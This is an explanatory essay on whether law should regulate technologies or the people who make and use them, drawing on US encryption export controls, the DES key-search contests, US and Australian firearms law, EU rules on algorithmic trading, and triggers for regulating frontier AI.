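# Regulating a Technology or Regulating Those Who Use It: Encryption, Firearms, Algorithmic Trading, Biotechnology and Frontier AI

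## What a law can aim at: the thing, its maker, its seller or its user

A law meant to limit a technology's harms can aim at the technology itself, based on its strength, its features or how it was made. It can also aim at the people and firms that make, sell or use it. Lawmakers have tried both approaches with encryption, firearms, algorithmic trading and biotechnology, and now face the same choice with the most capable AI systems.

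In the 1990s, American export controls on encryption depended first on the thing being exported. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a very long secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In December 1996, the US Department of Commerce set new export terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996). Exporters who met certain conditions could sell a product with a 56-bit key abroad under a standing exception to the licensing requirement, but an ordinary product with a longer key did not qualify.

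Twenty years later the European Commission regulated computer programs that send orders to financial markets by placing duties on the firms that run them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires an investment firm to have clear methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before using it, however simple or fast the algorithm is. The firm keeps "full responsibility" for the testing and for any changes the program needs.

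The encryption limit is an artefact-centred rule because it applies based on a property of the thing, such as its strength, features, origin or contents. The testing rule is actor-centred because it applies based on who someone is or what they do. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) uses a finer division into artefacts, actors and activities. This section groups activities with actors, since a rule about an activity binds whoever carries it out. A rule against hovering a drone over a neighbour's garden, for example, restricts the pilot but not the drone's design. Few rules are purely one kind or the other. Even the trading regulation has to define algorithmic trading to establish which firms it binds.

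### Developers, gatekeepers and deployers

An "actor-centred" law may regulate any of the actors who make, supply or use a technology. The developer is the person or firm that makes it, such as a gun manufacturer, a seed company or an AI laboratory. The deployer is the person or firm that uses it, such as a gun owner, a farmer or a bank running a model on loan applications. Between them there may be a gatekeeper, which is a seller or other intermediary that the law requires to check customers or orders.

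American federal gun law relies heavily on regulating makers and sellers. According to Crootof and Ard, the Gun Control Act of 1968 requires people who sell firearms, or make them for sale, to hold a licence and to work in ways that let the government trace the weapons. These requirements don't apply to someone who makes a gun for personal use. That omission mattered little when making a working gun at home took expensive equipment and real skill. It matters more now that people can print guns at home, because they can do so without dealing with a licensed maker or seller.

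A duty on developers can take effect before a product spreads, but developers may have little idea what their customers will do with it. Deployers know the use, but there may be thousands of them, with little power to alter what they bought. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that this trade-off varies even within AI. The developer of a system for a single task, such as screening job applicants, often builds it together with the customer, and both can foresee much of what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, and foreseeability is a basic limit on legal liability. Courts do not, for example, hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. Wang and colleagues still see no case for exempting general-purpose developers, because they are few and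 control the core components on which everyone downstream depends.

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers (its nearest word for developers), deployers, importers and distributors. A deployer who substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, legally becomes a provider. Wang and colleagues argue that these roles are hard to separate in practice. Once a company has trained a model further on its own data and built it into a product, a court may struggle to work out whose contribution caused the harm.

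### Trigger, duty-bearer and duty

People arguing over what to regulate often confuse three questions: what brings someone or something under the law (the trigger), who then has to act (the duty-bearer), and what they have to do (the duty). The answers need not all concern the same person or thing.

The 1996 encryption rule tied a property of the product, its 56-bit key, to demands about the exporter's future business. To get the exception, the exporter had to make "satisfactory commitments" to build or market recoverable encryption, which lets an authorised third party read the encrypted data, and to help build the international infrastructure for it.

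The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, an American statute of 1994, has the opposite arrangement, with an actor as its trigger and a duty that concerns equipment. As Paul Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) describes, it applies to telecommunications carriers and requires them to design their systems so that police with lawful authority can tap them. Classifying the encryption rule as "regulating technology" and the wiretap statute as "regulating companies" correctly identifies their triggers but leaves out most of what the two laws required.

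Separating a law's trigger from the duties it imposes matters for AI because an objection to the trigger may not apply to the duties. A statute might cover only models above some level of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and require their developers to write a safety plan and report accidents. If training compute turns out to be a poor guide to danger, lawmakers can replace that trigger and keep both requirements. One proposal would instead use traits of the company, such as its research spending.

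### Why rules fall out of step, and whether neutral drafting helps

Danger is hard to measure, so lawmakers use a measurable proxy for it, such as key length or training compute. A proxy works only while the facts that link it to danger remain true. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, looked at railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet and found the same four legal problems recurring: a new technology may need its own law, people may be unable to tell how existing law applies to it, existing rules may cover too much or too little, and those rules may become obsolete.

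Bennett Moses describes three ways a rule can become obsolete. People may stop doing what the rule governs. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which was then done on tape, but the copying moved to computers and the internet. The facts that justified a rule may also change. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, separate frequencies were the only way to stop stations from interfering with each other, but engineers have since found others. Finally, enforcement may become too expensive, as when speeding drivers buy radar detectors. Lawmakers who write an imprecise rule have often accepted the imprecision in exchange for clarity or a political compromise. Because new technology upsets that trade-off only later, Bennett Moses is slow to blame them for the original drafting.

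The usual remedy is technology-neutral drafting, which describes purposes, effects or functions instead of naming a kind of device. Ohm's example is an American surveillance statute that once covered devices that record the "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. In 2001 Congress replaced that phrase with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which also fits the internet. Crootof and Ard treat neutrality as a matter of degree. A park authority could ban AK-47s, all guns, all weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. Each broader version covers more future cases but is harder to apply.

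Making a law technology-neutral and aiming it at actors are separate choices. A town ordinance in New York State directs people who use leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy", so it regulates users but covers only one machine. The US computer-hacking statute applies only when a computer is involved, but it defines "computer" so broadly that a federal appeals court counted every mobile phone and iPod as one.

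Bennett Moses tests the promise of technological neutrality on a hypothetical rule about car brakes. A law requiring anti-lock brakes on every car would exclude other brakes that work as well, so the drafter replaces it with a maximum stopping distance on a wet road. Then somebody invents a car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, which is safe but fails the test. The drafter can instead ban harmful collisions with stationary objects, but that wording will also fail to suit some later vehicle. The most general law would tell everyone to act so as to preserve human life, which no car designer could use. She advises drafting at the highest level of generality at which a law still works in practice, and leaving the detail to an expert agency that can amend its rules faster than a legislature can. That advice is partly out of date, because she relied on the deference that American courts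 then gave to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

Ohm rejects technology neutrality as a default. Its defenders want similar technologies to be treated alike, want statutes to last, and doubt that legislators understand technical detail. He replies that some differences between technologies deserve different rules, that neutral laws avoid covering too little by covering too much, and that they shift decisions from the legislature to the executive. His main example is the wiretap statute of 1994, which Congress wrote with digital telephone exchanges in mind but applied to carriers in general. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband and internet calls, which had barely come up when Congress debated it. A narrow law has what Ohm calls a technology sunset. It lapses when people move to a new technology, and the government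 has to ask the legislature again.

His argument is strongest for his own subject, state surveillance, where he thinks the background rules give enough protection after a narrow statute lapses. When a dangerous product has no such rules, a sunset clause removes the protection just when the product changes.

Others would rely mainly on existing law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls technology-specific statutes "bespoke but brittle" and prefers the general tools of the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, observes that Congress rarely passes new law for a new technology and that old statutes often apply to new problems. The Copyright Act of 1976, for example, now governs disputes over training AI models. Nuclear weapons were an exception, because no earlier statute came close to covering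 them. This is a fair correction to the complaint that law always lags behind technology. But existing law does less to address severe and irreversible harms, since a lawsuit usually comes after the injury. Wang and colleagues, who generally favour rules about uses and consequences, accept technical proxies when a neutral rule is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

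### How to tell whether a rule held up

Five tests are useful here: under-inclusion, over-inclusion, update lag, substitution and survival in court.

A rule is under-inclusive if it misses dangerous cases and over-inclusive if it catches harmless ones, and both depend on the rule's purpose. Bennett Moses imagines a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban catches a silent "bubble car" that hurts nobody and may miss a noisy "hover car" that flies overhead. If the park authority only wanted to keep wheels off the grass, missing the hover car would not be a fault. Actor-centred rules can be under-inclusive too. Crootof and Ard point to American privacy laws that bind libraries, bookshops and "financial institutions" but miss data aggregators, which gather much the same information from apps and web browsing.

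Update lag is the time between a change that defeats a rule and the rule's amendment. It can last decades. A California statute of 1872 presumed a husband to be the father of his wife's child if the couple lived together and he was not impotent. Lawyers were using blood tests in paternity cases by the 1930s, but the statute did not provide for them until 1980.

Substitution is a move to a product, person or place that the rule does not cover. For example, couples may cross a border to escape limits on fertility treatment. Substitution can be welcome if the substitute avoids the harm, but it can also be what the legal scholar Dan Burk calls "perverse innovation", a workaround that obeys the rule's text and defeats its purpose. People who substitute are using a gap in the rule's coverage. The gap itself is called under-inclusion, and it exists whether or not anyone uses it.

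Courts may strike down even a well-aimed rule if it conflicts with a constitution or exceeds an agency's powers. One federal appeals court upheld the extension of the wiretap statute to the internet. Another upheld a ban on distributing tools that unlock copy-protected DVDs. The defendant had argued that his decryption code was protected speech, and the court accepted that code is partly expressive but still upheld the ban.

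A law's survival on the statute book is little evidence that it still works. Crootof and Ard note that New York still requires passenger elevators open to the public to have a seat for the operator, though elevators stopped needing operators long ago. They call the Audio Home Recording Act a dead letter within six years of its passage, without any repeal. An over-broad law can also last for decades because officials decline to enforce it. A rule has held up only if it still changes people's behavior in a way that bears on the harm. By the same standard, a rule that lapsed after serving its purpose did not fail.

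### The four regimes

American export law treated encryption as a munition until the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) moved all encryption without a specifically military design to the Commerce Department's list. By June 2002, the member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed to drop key-length limits for mass-market products, according to a later rule in the Federal Register (2002). Governments also tried to get police access built into the products.

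American gun law regulates sales through licences and customer checks, and it regulates the guns themselves by banning those with certain features.

In biotechnology, whether EU law on modified crops applies depends on how breeders made the plant. Wang and colleagues report that seed producers responded to controls on recombinant DNA (spliced genetic material) by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, with risks that may be at least as great. Other rules bind laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, or concern firms that sell DNA made to order.

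Algorithmic trading is the clearest case of duties on deployers. The European Commission reasoned in its memorandum to the *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016) that the risks "can be present in any trading model supported by electronic means", so there was little reason to single out one kind of program. Britain kept the duty to test after leaving the EU, and in October 2025 it was still in the version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) held by the FCA, the country's financial regulator.

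## Numerical limits: encryption key lengths

Of these four regimes, encryption export control came closest to regulating by a single number. Officials could check a product's key length without judging who would buy the product or why, and outsiders could measure how much protection each permitted length gave.

### What each bit adds

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values. That is about 1.1 trillion for 40 bits and about 72,000 trillion for 56. An attacker who knows no flaw in the encryption method can still try the keys one by one until the message turns into readable text, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

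The number of seconds needed to try every k-bit key is 2ᵏ divided by the number of keys tested per second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and two companies built a machine to attack the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Banks and businesses worldwide used DES, a 56-bit encryption method that IBM and the US government developed in the 1970s. According to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, the machine tested 92 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take the following times:

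| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.4 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The machine held more than 1,800 custom chips, each with 24 search units. Each unit tried keys on part of the encrypted message and kept only those whose output could be ordinary text. A desktop computer then tested those keys more strictly. The project cost less than $250,000, most of it for research and design. The builders found the key in 56 hours after searching about a quarter of the possible keys, whereas an attacker has to search half on average.

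Faster computers weaken any fixed key length. If search speed doubles every 18 months, an attacker can try twice as many keys in the same time, so a key loses one bit of protection every 18 months. At that rate, searching all 56-bit keys would take as long as searching all 40-bit keys did 24 years earlier.

### The 40-bit allowance of 1992

Encryption by computer began as a tool of the military and the intelligence agencies. Until 1983 every export needed its own licence from the State Department. Encryption was legally a munition, which meant, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), that the State Department could take as long as it liked to decide on a licence, could refuse on broad grounds of national interest, and did not have to defend its decision in court. The Commerce Department, which controlled civilian goods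 with military uses, had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, and had to consider whether foreign firms already sold an equivalent.

Sellers therefore wanted their products on the Commerce list, and officials moved some there in stages. In 1990 officials moved products that only confirmed a user's identity or detected tampering. In 1992, after an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, they moved mass-market software that kept data secret with a 40-bit key, if it used either of two commercial methods, RC2 or RC4.

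The allowance also required that users be unable to alter the encryption or run the same data through both methods. If two computers used a public key to agree on their secret one, the public key could have at most 512 bits. The State Department tested each product by sending the seller sample data and a key, then comparing the encrypted result with the correct one. It published these conditions in a newsletter and could change them without inviting public comment. The Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

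The controls always depended on who would use the encryption and for what purpose, as well as on key length. Products meant solely for banking could use keys of any length, because officials accepted that the world's financial system deserved strong protection. American-controlled companies abroad could usually get a licence for stronger encryption for their own use. Limiting the banking exemption to banks made sense while they were the main customers for encryption, but it became harder to justify once shops and manufacturers also began to take payments online.

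### The key-breaking contests

Programmers soon tested the permitted lengths in public. In July 1995 Hal Finney challenged readers of a cryptography mailing list to recover an order that Netscape's web software had encrypted with a 40-bit key. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, did it in eight days. The security company RSA began setting harder challenges in January 1997. The results below come mostly from Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

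| Date | Key | Time | Share of keys tried | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40-bit | 8 days | just over half | about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | 32 hours | 47% | computers of about 200 people |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | 8 days | – | one $83,000 graphics computer |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | 3.5 hours | – | a cluster at Berkeley and some other machines |
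| 1997 | 48-bit | 13 days | 58% | up to 5,000 at once |
| 1997 | 56-bit (DES) | about 90 days | 52% | up to 14,000 in a day |
| 1997 | 56-bit (RC5) | 250 to 270 days | 47% | tens of thousands |
| early 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | 39 days | 88% | tens of thousands |
| July 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | 56 hours | 25% | one purpose-built machine, under $250,000 |
| January 1999 | 56-bit (DES) | 22 hours | 22% | the same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs |

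Average search speed in the DES contests rose from 4.8 billion keys a second in 1997 to 199 billion in January 1999. This 41-fold increase removed more than five bits of protection in under two years, while a doubling every 18 months would have removed little more than one. Contestants gained the rest by designing special chips and recruiting more computers. Anyone who sets a limit by forecasting chip speeds alone will overestimate how long it lasts. Searching for a 64-bit key still took much longer. By October 2001, volunteers had spent 1,470 days looking for one and had covered 60% of the keys.

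Specialists had expected someone to break DES. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine that would find a DES key every day, and in 1993 Michael Wiener estimated that a $1 million machine could find one every three and a half hours. But nobody had publicly built such a machine before the Electronic Frontier Foundation did. Its *Cracking DES* explains that the group wanted to answer officials who maintained that reading one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar computers.

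The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, hired seven experts, including Diffie and Wiener, to estimate the key lengths customers needed. According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), they recommended at least 75 bits to protect data at the time, and at least 90 bits for new systems that had to protect it for another 20 years.

The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read data protected by exported encryption, so a breakable 40-bit key suited its purpose. Faster computers made these keys easier to break, both for the agencies and for thieves and rival companies. Businesses found the limit unacceptable long before it stopped being useful for spying.

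### From 40 bits to any length, 1996 to 2000

In 1996 the Clinton administration offered to allow exports of encryption with longer keys in return for government access. Industry had already objected to the Clipper chip, a government-designed encryption chip with spare keys held by the government. Under the rules of December 1996, a company could export a product with a key of any length if authorities could recover the key. Companies that committed to recoverable encryption could also export 56-bit products without key recovery, but this exception was to last only two years. Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes the policy as an indirect way to influence the American market. No law limited encryption inside the United States, but most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions.

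The move to the Commerce Department helped exporters less than they might have hoped. Clinton's order declared that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and it suspended the usual legal requirement to consider foreign availability.

The industry's main complaint was still that encryption products were available from foreign suppliers. A 1997 survey counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and a 1999 study at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, but the policy changed before anyone could test that projection.

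The administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in rules issued on 31 December 1998, when the two-year offer was about to expire. It also let insurers, health organisations and, with some restrictions, online merchants abroad receive stronger products. The DES machine had found its key only two months before Vice President Gore announced these changes, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* credits input from industry groups. In December 1998, while Washington was loosening its rules, the Wassenaar countries extended their shared control list to mass-market encryption software with keys above 64 bits, which the list had not previously covered.

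By 1999 industry and privacy groups had taken their case to Congress. Five House committees considered a bill to liberalise exports and produced conflicting versions, but Congress never passed it. In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export products of any key length, after a technical review, to private users everywhere except in seven countries it listed as supporters of terrorism. They could also export retail products to governments. Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft regulations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the final version of January 2000 widened the definition of "retail" and eased the treatment of source code. In October 2000 the government removed the distinction between public and private buyers for 23 countries, including the EU's members, and generally ended the 30-day wait before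 shipping there.

### What the limits achieved while they lasted

After talking to senior officials, the Council's committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which officials did not expect to stop for good, and to let the government inspect and influence commercial products before sale. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office in charge, argued that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their plans. It answered complaints about foreign competition by saying that American products dominated the world market and were generally better.

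In fiscal year 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration received 1,753 licence applications for encryption. It approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned 165 without action. The low denial rate is a poor measure of the rules' effect, because a company that expected trouble could weaken its product's encryption or not apply.

The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. Very few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, and more than half of world sales in information technology came from the United States. Foreign specialist products were available, but some were badly designed, including a British product that accepted a single-character key.

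The limits were probably responsible for only part of that effect. Few Americans used encryption either, though no law stopped them, so lack of interest probably explained some of the slow uptake abroad. Major powers built their own systems, and hostile states were the least likely to respect a software licence. The limits were least effective against determined users, who included some of the government's most important targets, and most effective against people who would use encryption only if it came with their office software.

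The export limits on key length also weakened security in the United States. Netscape sold Americans a strong version of its browser in shops, but far more of them downloaded the weak version, which it offered online worldwide. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit module that users could replace, though the committee expected many would not. Most sites distributing Kerberos, a program for verifying users' identities, removed all its encryption code to avoid trouble, even though the rules exempted identity checks.

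### Copyable code and the First Amendment

The government could control encryption hardware much as it controlled other munitions. Software was harder to control, because a disk with encryption on it looks like any other disk, and anyone abroad who has one copy can make more. American companies could also avoid the rules legally, for example by selling a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would then add it.

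Officials responded by widening the controls. They claimed authority over programs that contained no encryption but had an interface through which users could add it. The 1996 rules also forbade Americans to knowingly help foreigners develop controlled encryption without a licence. The government needed this actor-centred rule because people could carry the relevant knowledge abroad in their heads.

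Export controls on source code, the form of a program that people write and read, also raised a constitutional problem. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics professor, wanted to post his encryption program, Snuffle, on the internet, which the rules treated as an export. In 1996 a federal court in California held that his source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing.

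By then the government had moved encryption to the Commerce Department, but the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) reached the same result on the new rules. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* reports that Judge Betty Fletcher compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations. She wrote that any licensing of expression must cause only a brief delay and allow a quick appeal in which the censor has to prove that suppression is needed. Less than five months later, in September 1999, the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The administration announced its relaxation the same month.

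Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. He lost in the district court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges in these cases disagreed mainly over whether source code expresses ideas or is a working tool. Clinton's 1996 order had treated it as a tool and justified control by the software's "functional capacity".

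The two cases made it legally risky to require licences for publishing code. They did not decide whether the government could limit the key length of a finished commercial product, and the January 2000 rules removed much of the pressure to settle that question in court.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Web software kept the weak "export-grade" options long after most exporters had stopped needing them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers agree on an encryption method. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker positioned between them could often force them to use a 512-bit public key, the maximum under the 1992 allowance. Such a key is much weaker than its length might lead people to expect, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value. By 2001 a team had broken one by factoring a 512-bit number, using 292 computers and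 a Cray supercomputer over several months.

The FREAK attack, announced on 3 March 2015, exploited bugs in browsers. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable that day, compared with 6.5% in a later scan. Between the same two scans, the share fell from 26.3% to 11.8% among all secure web servers and from 9.6% to 8.5% among those at the million most popular domains.

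The Logjam attack, disclosed two months later, exploited a flaw in the web's encryption protocol itself. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 8.4% of the top million domains, 3.4% of browser-trusted sites and 14.8% of mail servers using one common protocol were vulnerable. Many servers relied on the same prime number, so an attacker could do the hardest part of the calculation once for that prime and then break individual connections quickly. Doing this for the most common 512-bit prime was enough to attack 80% of the web servers that still allowed keys this short.

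These figures count servers open to attack, not people harmed. Engineers also had 15 years to remove the weak options, so the export rules only partly explain why the servers were vulnerable. But when a legislature or agency makes companies build a weakness into widely used products, changing the rule does not remove the weakness.

### The key-length trigger today

American export law still sets key-length thresholds for its main encryption control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length* lists them as 56 bits for encryption that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, 512 bits for the main older public-key systems, and 112 bits for elliptic-curve systems, which need shorter keys. A product within these limits falls outside the control.

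The bureau succeeded the Bureau of Export Administration. Its *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) added some methods designed to resist quantum computers. It also replaced the trigger's reference to 56 bits "or equivalent" with a reference to a list of described algorithms, because experts had not settled on a way to compare the new methods with the old. Until then, the list of algorithms had not changed since 1998.

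The 56-bit threshold has lasted because it no longer determines what companies may sell abroad. In 1997 the government began work on a replacement for DES with keys of 128 to 256 bits, and any product using keys that long is far above the threshold. Products above it are subject to the control, and a standing exception then determines what the exporter must do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last updated in February 2025, lets makers of most ordinary encryption products classify the products themselves and ship them at once. In 2010, this replaced a 30-day wait for most mass-market products. Since 2021, makers of many mass-market products have not had to report their classifications, and people who publish encryption source code have had to email the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

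Exporters of more sensitive products must file a classification request and usually wait 30 days before shipping outside a list of favoured countries. These products include non-public source code, tools for breaking into networks, products customised for governments, and high-capacity network equipment with keys above 80 bits. The rules also depend on the buyer. American companies' foreign subsidiaries can receive most encryption products without review, but the exception excludes countries under embargo or on the terrorism list. A maker of high-capacity network equipment can ship to a bank in a favoured country as soon as it files its request, but it needs a licence to sell the same equipment elsewhere to a government body that the rules class as sensitive.

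## Lists of forbidden features: firearms

Export officials could check encryption products against one number, key length. Guns have no equivalent, so American law has mostly defined the guns it restricts by how they work or which parts they have. Congress's definition of a machine gun, which is based on how the gun fires, has stayed essentially the same since 1934. Congress's ban on assault weapons, which defined many of them by their parts, lasted ten years, and manufacturers got around much of it by removing parts.

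### The machine-gun definition

Submachine guns reached the commercial market in the 1920s, and gangsters soon used them to rob banks and ambush police. Congress responded with the National Firearms Act of 1934, which created a strict system of taxation and registration for machine guns, according to a court brief by the Constitutional Accountability Center (2024). The tax on each transfer was $200, roughly the price of a new submachine gun. Congress never adjusted the tax for inflation, and it is still $200 for machine guns.

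The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) enforces the National Firearms Act. ATF's *National Firearms Act Definitions* gives the current definition of a machine gun, which covers any weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". A machine gun keeps firing after one trigger press, whereas a semiautomatic gun loads the next cartridge by itself but fires only one shot per press. The definition also includes a machine gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, and parts intended solely for converting another weapon into a machine gun.

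In 1986 Congress made it a crime to transfer or possess a machine gun, with exceptions for government bodies and for guns that people lawfully owned before the ban took effect. This capped the civilian supply at fewer than 200,000 registered guns, and buyers now pay tens of thousands of dollars for one.

This rule arguably held up for decades. Early machine guns worked in many ways. As Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounted in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), some fired when the shooter pulled a trigger and others at the push of a thumb, and many relied on recoil to keep firing. Congress named none of these mechanisms, so a manufacturer could not escape the law by inventing another one.

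The wording was only one reason the definition worked, however. Congress acted when few civilians owned machine guns, and it paired the definition with actor-centred duties, requiring owners to register their guns and pay the tax. The 1986 freeze then made legal machine guns too expensive for most criminals.

### The two-feature test of 1994

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of new "semiautomatic assault weapons" and of new magazines (the containers that feed cartridges into a gun) that held more than ten rounds. The law banned certain models by name, such as the Colt AR-15, along with copies of them. *Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines* (2025) explains that it also banned other guns that had two or more features from a list.

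The list for rifles had five features and applied only to semiautomatic rifles that could take a detachable magazine. The table below applies the list to an imaginary rifle of this kind, before and after its maker removes the bayonet mount.

| Listed feature | Original rifle | Modified rifle |
|---|---|---|
| Folding or telescoping stock | no | no |
| Protruding pistol grip | yes | yes |
| Bayonet mount | yes | no |
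| Flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel to hold one | no | no |
| Grenade launcher | no | no |
| Number of features | 2 | 1 |
| Legal to make and sell? | no | yes |

Removing a rifle's bayonet mount only prevents someone from attaching a bayonet. The rifle still fires the same cartridges at the same speed and takes the same magazines.

A pistol grip can help a shooter control a rifle during rapid fire, and a folding stock makes the rifle easier to hide. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* records that opponents of the ban called the listed features largely cosmetic, which is a slight exaggeration. But the test gave every feature the same weight, so manufacturers could remove whichever ones their customers would miss least.

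The Violence Policy Center's *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons* (2004) estimated that manufacturers had marketed more than a million "post-ban" assault weapons since 1994. The Center was campaigning for a stricter law and used a broader definition of an assault weapon than Congress had. The law allowed the guns it counted, so its estimate measures the substitution of legal guns for banned ones.

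The magazine limit was harder to design around, and it more directly addressed the harm by restricting how many shots a person can fire before reloading. But Congress let people keep and resell guns and magazines they already owned, and importers could bring in more magazines made before the ban. Buyers can also stock up while a legislature debates a ban. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found limited evidence that sales and prices of the affected products rise before a ban begins.

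### What the ban achieved

The criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the ban twice for the Justice Department's research institute. In the first study, he and Jeffrey Roth compared gun murders in 1995 with a projection from earlier trends. Their best estimate was a fall of 6.7%, but they could not rule out that the ban had no effect.

In the second evaluation, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), Koper, Woods and Roth compared police data from six cities before and after the ban. They measured the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons, so that the general fall in crime during the 1990s would not look like an effect of the law. The share fell in every city, by 17% to 72%.

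Most of the decline in criminals' use of assault weapons came from assault pistols. The researchers found no clear fall in the use of assault rifles, partly because criminals could use the modified versions. In the four cities with suitable data, criminals' use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s, which offset the decline in assault weapons. Koper and colleagues attributed this to the huge stock of exempt magazines.

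Eliminating assault weapons entirely would have had a limited effect on crime, because before the ban they accounted for about 2% of gun crimes in most studies and no more than 8% in any. The Washington Times (2004) quoted a report's conclusion that the effects of renewing the ban would probably be "small at best". The report also concluded that it was too early for a final verdict. Congress let the ban expire on 13 September 2004, while many of the magazines it exempted were still in circulation, so nobody learned what effect the ban would have had once those magazines wore out.

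RAND, a research organisation, has reviewed the wider evidence on American gun laws since the 2010s. It calls evidence "inconclusive" when the acceptable studies conflict or are too uncertain to show a direction. The next grade up, "limited", may rest on a single sound study that no comparable study contradicts. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) raised the grade for magazine bans to limited evidence that such bans may reduce mass shootings and the resulting deaths. RAND (2026) published the fifth edition of its review in January. The following month, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2026), quoted RAND's grades for effects on mass shootings, which were still "limited" for magazine bans and "inconclusive" for assault weapon bans.

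The gun lobby cites these grades to argue that the evidence supports neither kind of ban. But an inconclusive grade does not show that a law has no effect, and mass shootings are so rare that even a real effect would be hard to detect. The higher grade for magazine limits fits the argument that a large magazine makes a gun more dangerous than a bayonet mount does, though the evidence is too thin to settle the question.

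About a dozen states have their own bans on assault weapons, which may not survive in court. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review the bans in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney reports that the question is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess AR-15s and similar semiautomatic rifles. The justices heard the case on 2 December, and ABC15's *Supreme Court seems split* (2026) reports that they appeared divided.

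### Australia's 1996 reform

Australia's ban covered guns that people already owned. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within weeks the national and state governments agreed to ban most civilians from owning semiautomatic rifles and shotguns, as well as pump-action shotguns. They bought back about 650,000 guns. They also agreed on actor-centred rules that required every owner to have a licence and a "genuine reason" for having a gun, and to register each one.

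In 2016 Simon Chapman and two colleagues reported that Australia had 13 shootings with at least five deaths in the 18 years before the 1996 reform and none in the 20 years after. Gun deaths also fell faster after the reform than before. But suicides and homicides by other means fell even more, so the researchers could not determine whether the reform had caused the drop in gun deaths.

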